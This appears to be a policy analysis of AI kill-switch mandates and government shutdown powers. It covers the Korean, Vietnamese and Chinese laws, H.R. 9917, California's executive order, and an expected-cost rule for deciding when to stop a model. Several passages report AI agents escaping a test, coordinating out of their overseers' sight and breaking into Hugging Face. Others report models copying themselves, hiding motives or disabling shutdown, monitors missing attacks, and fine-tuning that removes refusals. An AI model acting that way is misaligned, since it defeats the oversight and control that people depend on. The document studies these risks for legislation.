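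Korean law lets the government order an emergency shutdown but doesn't require companies to build a kill switch. Under the older of two laws, companies must comply with an emergency request unless they have good cause not to, but the minister can only recommend that they build the means to comply. A company that had never built a shutdown mechanism might argue that not having one was good cause. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no single body is responsible for using it. The newer AI act, in force since January 2026, funds research into emergency shutdown but doesn't require a shutdown capability.

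Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities most clearly. The company must act after a serious incident, and an agency can order a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. A duty to suspend a system implies an ability to do so, though the law has no separate requirement to build or test a shutdown capability.

China's rules mainly control information. The 2023 measures treat a model that produces banned content as the emergency. The 2026 measures on AI that imitates human companionship address security threats more generally and require providers to keep records when they stop a service. But the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), even when someone's life or health is involved.

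California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, is the only American law among the seven. It deals with labelling rather than danger, but it requires a provider to cut off a customer that has modified the provider's system in a particular way. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which is not in Perez's survey, regulates AI that controls critical infrastructure. The bill originally required the ability to disable the AI and return to human control, but the enacted version appears to require only a risk-management policy. The rule applies to whoever deploys the AI in the facility, so it would not require a frontier developer to be able to stop its model.

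A company's own safety framework could in principle create a shutdown requirement, because SB 53 and its successors bind large developers to what they publish. Perez looked at Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. All three describe conditions for delaying or withholding development or deployment, but none provides for stopping a model that is already running. The companies' best-known safety policies therefore contain no shutdown commitment for a regulator to enforce, though the companies may describe incident response in other documents they publish to comply with state law.

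### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require a kill switch and let the federal government order a shutdown. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system, though early versions of SB 1047 would have given courts a similar power.

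Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to meet three conditions to be covered:

- it operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it makes that technology available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

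The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. It has no separate threshold for the number of operations.

These tests cover companies that run a model for customers, whether or not they trained it. Amazon could be responsible for the copies on its Bedrock service that the original developers can't reach. The bill probably wouldn't cover a company that only publishes weights for download, but it could cover a large company that sells access to the same weights. It exempts anyone who offers a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It has no rule on liability for those who modify a model.

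The revenue test in H.R. 9917 could leave out new models. The state laws use a company's total revenue, while H.R. 9917 uses revenue from "such technology". If that means each model separately, the bill would not cover a new model in its first calendar year, when it might be least well understood. Fable 5, for example, was released in June 2026 and had no revenue in 2025. The sponsors more likely meant revenue from all of a company's covered technology, but the wording is ambiguous.

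The thresholds would also be temporary. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, national security, the capabilities of the technology and how companies make model weights available. The Secretary could try to use these updates to cover publishers of open weights without new legislation.

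### What a covered company would have to be able to do

The Secretary would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce outputs;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
- shut the system down.

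H.R. 9917 doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference, and it doesn't mention training, which SB 1047's full shutdown expressly included. But SB 1047 didn't require companies to be able to suspend some users without suspending the rest. H.R. 9917 might encourage them to build the finer controls that Anthropic lacked in June 2026.

When writing the rule, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which is close to the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so the standards could appear three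 months after the binding rule that companies would want them to explain.

### The shutdown order and what would trigger it

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
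- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The examples of a loss of control include a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The definition does not require anyone to suffer harm. Read literally, it could cover quite trivial misbehaviour, so much would depend on the requirement that the Secretary's response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

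The power is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text grants it only after an incident has happened. If researchers discovered that a model would help design a pathogen when asked in a certain way, that would probably not count as an incident, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Secretary might have to wait until someone used the method outside a test, and then argue that a model following its user's instructions was pursuing a goal its developer had not intended. The government could hardly have used this bill for its June order against Anthropic if the order's only ground was the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found.

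Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Government inspectors would check this, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Perez found no other American proposal that requires a company to keep the evidence when it stops a model.

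A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But an order would have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't specify what a company must show before it can restart the model. After the June order, Anthropic had to negotiate its return to the market. Under H.R. 9917, the next developer would be in much the same position if the Secretary and the court both rejected its challenge.

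The penalties are far larger than those in the state laws. Violating the section could cost up to $2 million a day, and violating its provisions on emergency orders up to $20 million a day. A company that just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so one day at the $20 million maximum would cost it about two weeks of that revenue. Penalties would require notice and a hearing, and a minor violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

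In early October, Moran was still the only cosponsor and the bill was with the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Would H.R. 9917 have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion?

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report on Lieu's website, notes that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped. But the copy of the bill on the same site is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public. The drafters almost certainly did not have the incident in mind, so the incident is a useful test of their definitions.

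OpenAI would very probably have been a covered company, but the bill may not have applied to the research model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had never released it or earned anything from it. If a company is covered once any of its technology meets the three conditions, the duty to be able to stop "a covered technology" extends to its unreleased models too. If each model has to meet the conditions separately, the bill covers neither the research model nor GPT-5.6, the other model involved, which went on general release only in July 2026 and had no revenue from the year before.

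The bill also has an exclusion for testing, which covers red-teaming and "other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment but does not define the other phrase. The agents escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI did not stop the tests until 20 July. The Secretary could argue that the red-teaming ended on 8 July, when the agents reached the public internet and were no longer in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that everything the agents did, including the break-in, happened during a structured test.

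A court might well reject that argument, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. The bill would be much harder to apply to the earlier warning signs, because they appeared inside OpenAI's own systems during the evaluation. A stop at that point could still have prevented the intrusion.

Without the exclusion, the agents' conduct would easily have qualified as a loss of control, and the Secretary would not have needed to show $100 million in damage. Perez reports that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

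Detection would still have been a problem, because the Secretary can't determine that an incident has occurred before hearing about it, and a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, when it traced the intrusion to its own agents, its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version of the research model on 29 July. OpenAI went public after one day, but a company that used all 15 days could finish its response before the government knew about the incident.

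Assuming the bill applied, an order on 21 July would have required OpenAI to preserve its records and confirm that it had stopped every copy. Inspectors would have checked, and they might have found the version that OpenAI overlooked until the 29th. Congress could make the bill cover this kind of incident by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment and affects only systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

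### California's executive order and recommendations

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered a review of its best-known provision, the "kill switch". State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on several possible changes to AI law. The agency had to consider whether it would be technically feasible, and likely to be effective, to require a kill switch for frontier models and have an independent organisation continually verify that it works. SB 1047 would have had an auditor check compliance once a year.

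The order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Kuang (2026), in the CalMatters news report *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, likewise describes Newsom as facing alarm over rogue AI incidents and reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In 2024 Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and more evidence was available by September 2026.

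Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers on 23 September:

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who was the first White House chief digital officer;
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems;
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office;
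- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

None of them had led the group whose 2025 report shaped SB 53. Goldman listed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, go further than Newsom's executive order, which mentioned only the switch. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that companies should have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The final text of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, gave officials no such power, so California's government is now recommending more on this point than the bill contained.

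Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), which reprints a CalMatters story, adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This last resort would have been of little use in July 2026, when OpenAI did not yet know what its agents were doing. Other recommendations, more relevant to that problem, would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down and would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

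"Emergency" needs a definition. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for corporate risk managers, objects that the proposal doesn't specify what evidence would justify an order. Lawmakers have drafted a much more exact trigger for a far simpler problem. The PAUSE Act, a 2026 California bill on companion chatbots that did not become law, would have stopped a chatbot from conversing with a user after a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

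The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Members can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Newsom signed SB 813, which creates independent verification organisations, in September. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming one, so a kill-switch mandate could pass before anyone has state approval to check the switches.

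### How federal law could affect a state mandate

Congress could block state shutdown requirements through preemption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed. Under a ceiling, California could lose a kill-switch mandate even if Congress had not enacted one itself.

Preemption has been important for the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), another House bill on frontier AI. Bureau of AI reports that an update in November 2026 would add a federal floor for state AI laws, along with an Office of AI Security, broader incident reporting and civil penalties for near misses. If the earlier preemption clause covered state safety rules for frontier developers and had no such floor, it would have threatened a California kill-switch requirement. With a floor, the state could require verified shutdown protocols and let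 its own officials order a shutdown, even if the federal law did neither.

A floor would not remove every conflict. Federal law still prevails when a company can't obey both governments. If a federal official lawfully ordered a developer to keep a slowed-down model available to hospitals, and California ordered it to shut the same model down completely, the developer would have to follow the federal order. Congress could reduce the risk of conflicting orders by deciding in advance which government leads in an emergency.

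Two other federal proposals would also leave room for a stricter state law. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and Jacobs described it as a floor for the states. H.R. 9917 preempts state law only to exempt nonpublic information that companies give the Secretary from public-records requests, so a state regulator could still demand its own shutdown tests and publish the results.

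## Should the law require developers to be able to shut models down?

The case for requiring the largest developers to be able to stop the models they host is fairly good. The requirement would cost them little and push them to find the gaps in their procedures before an emergency. Letting officials order a stop is harder to get right. The US government has already forced a model offline without a dedicated law, and H.R. 9917, the most detailed proposal for such a law, doesn't specify how an order would end.

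Many people argue for or against kill-switch requirements and government shutdown orders together. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said the AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but would let the companies decide when to use it. Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026), a critical commentary from a think tank, instead groups the bill with proposals that would let government agencies order a shutdown. The Senate never debated the details. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

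### What a mandate would add

The simplest argument for a mandate is that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made this argument in Congressman Ted Lieu's press release introducing H.R. 9917, and Perez's survey of existing laws supports his claim.

The Center for Data Innovation replies that AI companies can already build tools to shut down their services, slow them or cut off individual users. This is largely true for hosted models, and Anthropic did it in an evening. But OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model in July. A mandate could help prevent such lapses if somebody checked compliance. Without checks, companies might do little more than add a paragraph to their safety policies.

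Lieu's press release also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. In the same release, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says Americans "overwhelmingly support" the government's power to shut models down. The poll, as Lieu describes it, was about the capability, so it is weak evidence that voters support letting the government order a shutdown.

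A better reason for a mandate is that it would make developers rehearse a shutdown before an emergency. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compare kill switches with the standard industrial emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect dangerous conditions (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). With these systems in place, a plant's operators don't have to work out during a fire which valve to close.

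OpenAI has since adopted something similar. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads what agents write as they reason and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

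The 30-minute rule requires staff to stop a suspicious test unless they can show that it is safe, whereas in June they could let one continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The rule might not have changed the June decision, because the staff knew that the activity came from a cybersecurity test and might have dismissed the alert as a false alarm.

OpenAI made these changes without a law, which weakens the case for legislation. But it made them after a serious incident, and a legal duty could make other companies prepare before they have one. H.R. 9917 would not quite do this, because it requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but not to practise using it.

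A fourth argument is that a company may hesitate to withdraw a product that earns money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in June, saying it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic disputed the facts, and the incident doesn't show that revenue affected its judgement. By contrast, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports H.R. 9917, expects developers that can monitor and stop their agents to win business, because customers will trust those agents.

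Both incentives are plausible, but they apply at different times. A company can advertise its shutdown procedure before an emergency, but using it during one means losing revenue and admitting a fault. This supports a power to order shutdowns more than a requirement to build a switch, since a company reluctant to use its switch already has one.

### Objections to the mandate

#### It would create a target for hackers

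*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an August 2026 CyberScoop opinion article by Luke O'Grady, calls the proposed switch a backdoor. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access to them. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. O'Grady expects attackers to look for similar weaknesses in a mandatory AI kill switch. The Center for Data Innovation warns that shutdown orders could be forged.

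The comparison to the Clipper Chip doesn't fit H.R. 9917 very well. Under the bill, an official would order the company to shut a model down, and its staff would do so with the company's own controls rather than a government-held switch. Hackers already have reason to attack those controls. As O'Grady acknowledges, the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Lost availability is easier to repair, because a company can restore a service after a malicious shutdown but can't make a stolen message secret again.

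The objection is stronger against a single control that stops every copy of a model at once, because someone who broke into it could interrupt thousands of businesses. A company could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and confirming any government order through a separate channel. These precautions take time, so the law would have to allow a few minutes for them.

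This objection is also in some tension with the claim that companies can already stop their models. A mandate adds little new risk if they can, but if they would have to build much more than they have now, it adds considerably more protection than critics acknowledge.

#### It would not reach the most difficult cases

A developer can't recall open weights after people download them, or shut down stolen copies. Rep. Ted Lieu accepts this in an article on his office's website. He confirms that H.R. 9917 as written would not affect open-weight models, calls them "a difficult problem", and leaves open including them in an alert system later.

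A shutdown mandate limited to copies the developer controls would not apply to downloaded copies. If the mandate covered every copy, no developer could comply after publishing the weights, so the law would in effect ban open releases above the threshold. The narrower version is more sensible, because a gap in a shutdown law is a poor reason to ban open models indirectly. Legislators who want to restrict open models should propose that openly and defend it. But even the narrower version gives a company a small incentive to publish weights instead of hosting a model, because publication would free it from the duty.

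National borders create a similar gap. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), a news report, quotes in its headline the objection that British restrictions would not protect Britain from systems built in the United States. This objection is serious for countries that host few leading developers. It is weaker against an American law, although such a law would not reach Chinese models running in China.

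#### The switch might fail when people need it

Semafor notes that models might resist being switched off by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have already caught models attempting all three. The Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the staff who are trying to stop it. The article, whose writers describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, favors rules on testing, security and resilience instead of a kill switch.

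Supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, cites tests in which models tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to outside servers. Chaudhry treats these attempts as a reason to secure the technical means and legal authority to shut down dangerous systems.

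The evidence favours a mandate only if it requires controls that the model can't reach. A model that can change the passwords protecting a shutdown switch can defeat the switch. Tests could show whether the model can reach the controls. The requirement would do little against a model that had already copied itself elsewhere, but it could make such copying harder.

Detection is a more immediate weakness. Axios describes an Anthropic exercise in which automated monitors examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitors missed half of the attacks all ten times, and caught only eight all ten times. Anthropic had specially designed these attacks, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. But they show that a company with an excellent switch could still never receive the warning that would prompt it to use the switch.

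If the switch failed, officials could not count on cutting the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully do so fast enough. They would first have to find the hardware, and cutting grid power might not stop it. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on on-site backup power. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. A working switch inside the company is more valuable because there is no dependable fallback.

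#### It might cover too much, or favour large companies

Paul asked whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that he also argued it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence. Kennedy rejected the proposal, saying it would cause further delay, and told Fox News that his Republican colleagues had "no appetite" for doing anything.

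Paul had a good point about procedure, because unanimous consent leaves no room to refine definitions. His medical example is less persuasive against H.R. 9917, whose thresholds would exclude any individual practice. A very large supplier of health software built on a frontier model could still meet those thresholds.

In the libertarian magazine Reason, Ibrahim (2026) predicts serious harm to competition (*'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*). Large companies can absorb a fixed compliance cost more easily than small ones. But a company at H.R. 9917's revenue threshold would spend only 1 per cent of one year's AI revenue on a shutdown system that cost $5 million, to take an arbitrary figure. O'Grady's objection that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger is more troubling, because it implies that the thresholds could miss a dangerous model from a smaller company.

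### Why give officials the power to order a stop?

The best argument for a statutory shutdown order is that the government will try to stop models anyway. The June order against Anthropic was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Three days after it arrived, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department was probably using its power to send an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export-licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

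Export law was poorly suited to this purpose. It clearly covers model weights, but Anthropic's customers never received them. It might cover dangerous information in a model's answers, but that would not obviously justify stopping foreigners from asking harmless questions. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers who use American software remotely, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but the facts unclear, and concluded that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

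A statute would help less if officials could bypass it. H.R. 9917 doesn't limit the use of export law, and the bill probably doesn't cover a newly discovered jailbreak, so officials in the same position as in June would have strong reason to send another export letter. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to order a domestic shutdown, or by applying the same standards of evidence and review to every power the government uses to order one.

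In an opinion article on his congressional office's website, Lieu also argues for an order by pointing out that governments already recall contaminated food and hazardous products, and that many machines have emergency stops. The comparison supports the principle that a manufacturer should not have the final say over a dangerous product, but it is weaker on how to establish the danger. An inspector can test a batch of food for bacteria and another laboratory can repeat the test, whereas in June Anthropic and the government looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

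The case for a shutdown order would be strongest if a company caused a serious incident and refused to act. No frontier developer is known to have done so. An official's power to issue an order might still be useful as a threat, since a company that knew one was coming could stop its model first.

### Objections to the order

#### Officials could misuse it or act on weak evidence

The June episode supports this objection as well as the case for a statute. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary from the time, complains that the government published no technical finding and no threshold that the models had crossed, and that there was no independent review. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon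 had been right to expel Anthropic. None of this proves that officials wanted to punish the company, but that motive is hard to rule out when the government keeps its evidence secret.

Shortly before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the proposals would draw accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Even so, a developer's support for such a power makes it harder to dismiss the idea as hostile to the industry.

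The safeguards in H.R. 9917 are fairly weak. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the two officials the Secretary must consult all belong to the same administration. The bill also sets no deadline for the report to Congress or for a court's decision on an appeal.

The bill in the U.S. Congress would require companies to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service". The Secretary could order a suspension only after an incident, but the bill defines incidents loosely, and a company's terms of service can prohibit many things unrelated to catastrophe. Congress could remove the reference to terms of service without weakening the response to an emergency.

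*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it is dangerously unclear who would trigger proposed AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who would trigger a shutdown, but it is much less precise about what would be shut off and when that would be justified. This imprecision remains the most serious objection to the bill.

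#### A stop could harm people who depend on the model

O'Grady expects AI agents to become part of banking, power grids and water systems. A shutdown order aimed at one dangerous agent could then interrupt services that millions of people need. The Center for Data Innovation says that cancelling an agent's passwords or restricting its network access may be enough.

This is a strong argument against making a full shutdown the automatic response, and H.R. 9917 partly addresses it by requiring action proportionate to the incident. It is a weaker argument against having the power at all, because a hospital that can't function without a particular model already needs a backup in case a cyberattack, bankruptcy or long technical fault at the developer makes the model unavailable.

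The harm would also depend on timing. Stopping a model that a power company uses to write reports is inconvenient at any hour, but if the model is helping to balance the grid, operators need warning and a tested way to take over. Officials should therefore know which critical services use a model before deciding to stop it. H.R. 9917 doesn't require companies to keep a list of those customers.

#### Foreign customers might look elsewhere

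According to the Center for Data Innovation, the June order showed foreign users that Washington could cut them off from powerful models without warning. O'Grady thinks a mandatory kill switch would strengthen European governments' fears about relying on American technology.

Some customers may well react this way. But they learned of the risk from an order issued under existing law, and rejecting H.R. 9917 would not remove that risk. A statute that set narrow grounds for such orders and gave a right of appeal might reassure foreign buyers, though much less if it left export law unchanged.

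### When is stopping worth the cost?

A simple rule can help separate disagreements about the danger from disagreements about the response. Stop the model when

p × H × r > C

where p is the probability that the harm will happen if nobody intervenes, H is the size of the harm, r is the share of it that a stop would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. The left side is the harm that a stop can be expected to prevent. Dividing both sides by H × r gives the minimum probability at which stopping is worthwhile, C ÷ (H × r).

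Suppose the harm would cost $1 billion, and a stop would cost $50 million and prevent half of the harm. The threshold is 50 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5), or 10 per cent. At a probability of 4 per cent, a stop would prevent an expected $20 million of harm and cost $50 million. At 20 per cent, it would prevent an expected $100 million for the same cost. All the figures here and in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | H | r | C | Stop if p exceeds |
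|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 billion | 0.5 | $50 million | 10% |
| Harm ten times as large | $10 billion | 0.5 | $50 million | 1% |
| Faster, rehearsed stop | $1 billion | 0.9 | $50 million | 5.6% |
| Most copies out of reach | $1 billion | 0.1 | $50 million | 50% |
| Hospitals and utilities without backups | $1 billion | 0.5 | $400 million | 80% |
| Slowing the model instead of stopping it | $1 billion | 0.3 | $5 million | 1.7% |

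The row on a faster stop shows what a mandate could achieve. If the harm builds up evenly over ten days, stopping after five days prevents half of it, and stopping after one prevents nine-tenths. A developer that has prepared to stop quickly can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence. Backups have a similar effect because they reduce C.

The last row shows a weakness in the simple rule, which compares stopping only with doing nothing. Officials should choose the measure with the largest expected benefit after subtracting its cost. At a probability of 10 per cent, slowing the model prevents $30 million of expected harm and costs $5 million, for a net benefit of $25 million. A full stop prevents $50 million and costs $50 million, for no net benefit. Moving from slowing to stopping prevents another fifth of the harm for another $45 million, so a full stop is the better choice only when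 the probability is above 22.5 per cent, more than twice the 10 per cent threshold under the simple rule.

Different people will also count different costs. Suppose the developer expects to pay for only $200 million of the $1 billion harm but would bear the whole $50 million cost of stopping. Stopping then makes sense for the developer only above 50 per cent. An official might have the opposite bias. If voters would blame the official for a disaster but hardly notice the disruption, the official might treat the $50 million cost as $10 million and stop the model at anything above 2 per cent. Either could make the wrong decision without being dishonest, which is a reason not to leave it entirely to either of them.

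The rule can't supply the probability, and there are too few comparable incidents to estimate it from past frequencies. A monitor that misses half of the attacks in a test also leaves a great deal of uncertainty. Dollar figures are a poor measure of deaths. For harms as large as human extinction, even a tiny probability would justify almost any cost, so the result depends entirely on whether anyone can estimate such probabilities meaningfully. The rule is most useful for harms in the middle range, where people can at least argue about each number separately.

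A short pause can be worthwhile even when a long one is not, because investigators may learn a lot in the first day. If a day's pause costs $3 million and could let investigators find out whether the probability is closer to 1 per cent or 40 per cent, it may be better than choosing immediately between a full shutdown and no action.

### How a better law could work

Congress could give officials different powers for different strengths of evidence. Credible evidence of serious danger might justify a pause of a day or two, or a limit on one ability. A longer or complete shutdown would require a written finding that a defined event had occurred and that milder measures would not be enough. H.R. 9917 applies part of this idea to the mandate, but it lets officials issue orders only after an incident. Allowing a short pause on credible evidence would let them respond to a dangerous jailbreak before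 anyone exploited it. The law would also need to prevent officials from renewing the pause repeatedly on the same evidence.

Court review of a shutdown order has to be quick to be useful. An order could expire after, say, seven days unless a court extended it, so the government would have to justify continuing the shutdown. Judges would need help from technical experts who worked for neither the developer nor the agency. The experts could examine secret evidence privately and publish a summary of their conclusions. These measures would answer much of the criticism of the June order without making officials wait for a trial before stopping an attack.

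Compensation is more controversial, and H.R. 9917 provides none. If the government had to pay for losses from an order that reviewers later found unjustified, officials would have a reason to consider the full cost of a shutdown. But the prospect of a large bill could also make them too reluctant to order one in a real emergency. One compromise would be to compensate customers, who had no control over the danger, and to pay the developer only if officials had acted without reasonable evidence. A developer whose carelessness caused the emergency should not receive compensation.

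The mandate should include drills. A company could show an independent inspector that it can list every running copy, including internal and experimental versions, and stop a selected group within a fixed time, without switching off the public service. Hospitals and utilities could practise moving to a backup during quiet periods. The inspector could also check whether staff know who has the authority to act at night, whether they can recognise a forged order, and whether an agent could interfere with the controls. A company that fails a drill should have to fix the problem and be tested again before it is fined, or companies will choose drills they are sure to pass.

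Finally, an order should state what the developer must do to bring the model back. The developer could restore it first in a test environment, then to a small group of approved customers, and then to the public, with monitoring at each step. The Commerce Department did roughly this in June, when it let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 before lifting the remaining controls. A statute could give the agency a deadline for judging each repair, and let the developer ask a court to restore access if the agency missed it.

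## How much can fine-tuning change a model's dangers?

Fine-tuning can strip an open-weight model of its safeguards, possibly for tens of dollars. Teaching the model dangerous skills it lacks takes more money and expertise, and OpenAI's own attempt in 2025 had modest results. Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in ways the modifier never intended. The case for holding modifiers liable depends partly on which of these effects causes the harm. The amount of computing used is a rough guide to how much skill fine-tuning adds, but a poor guide to whether it removes safeguards or causes unintended misbehavior.

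### OpenAI's attempt to make a model dangerous

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not have built such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's most effective reinforcement-learning methods.

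Researchers found that further training could cut a model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero while preserving its general abilities. They also tried to maximise its skill in biology and, separately, in hacking.

The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and had become better at using a web browser. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused the questions, while the altered model beat the human experts' baseline. But it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat the company's o3 model by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of giving novices meaningful help in creating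 a known biological threat.

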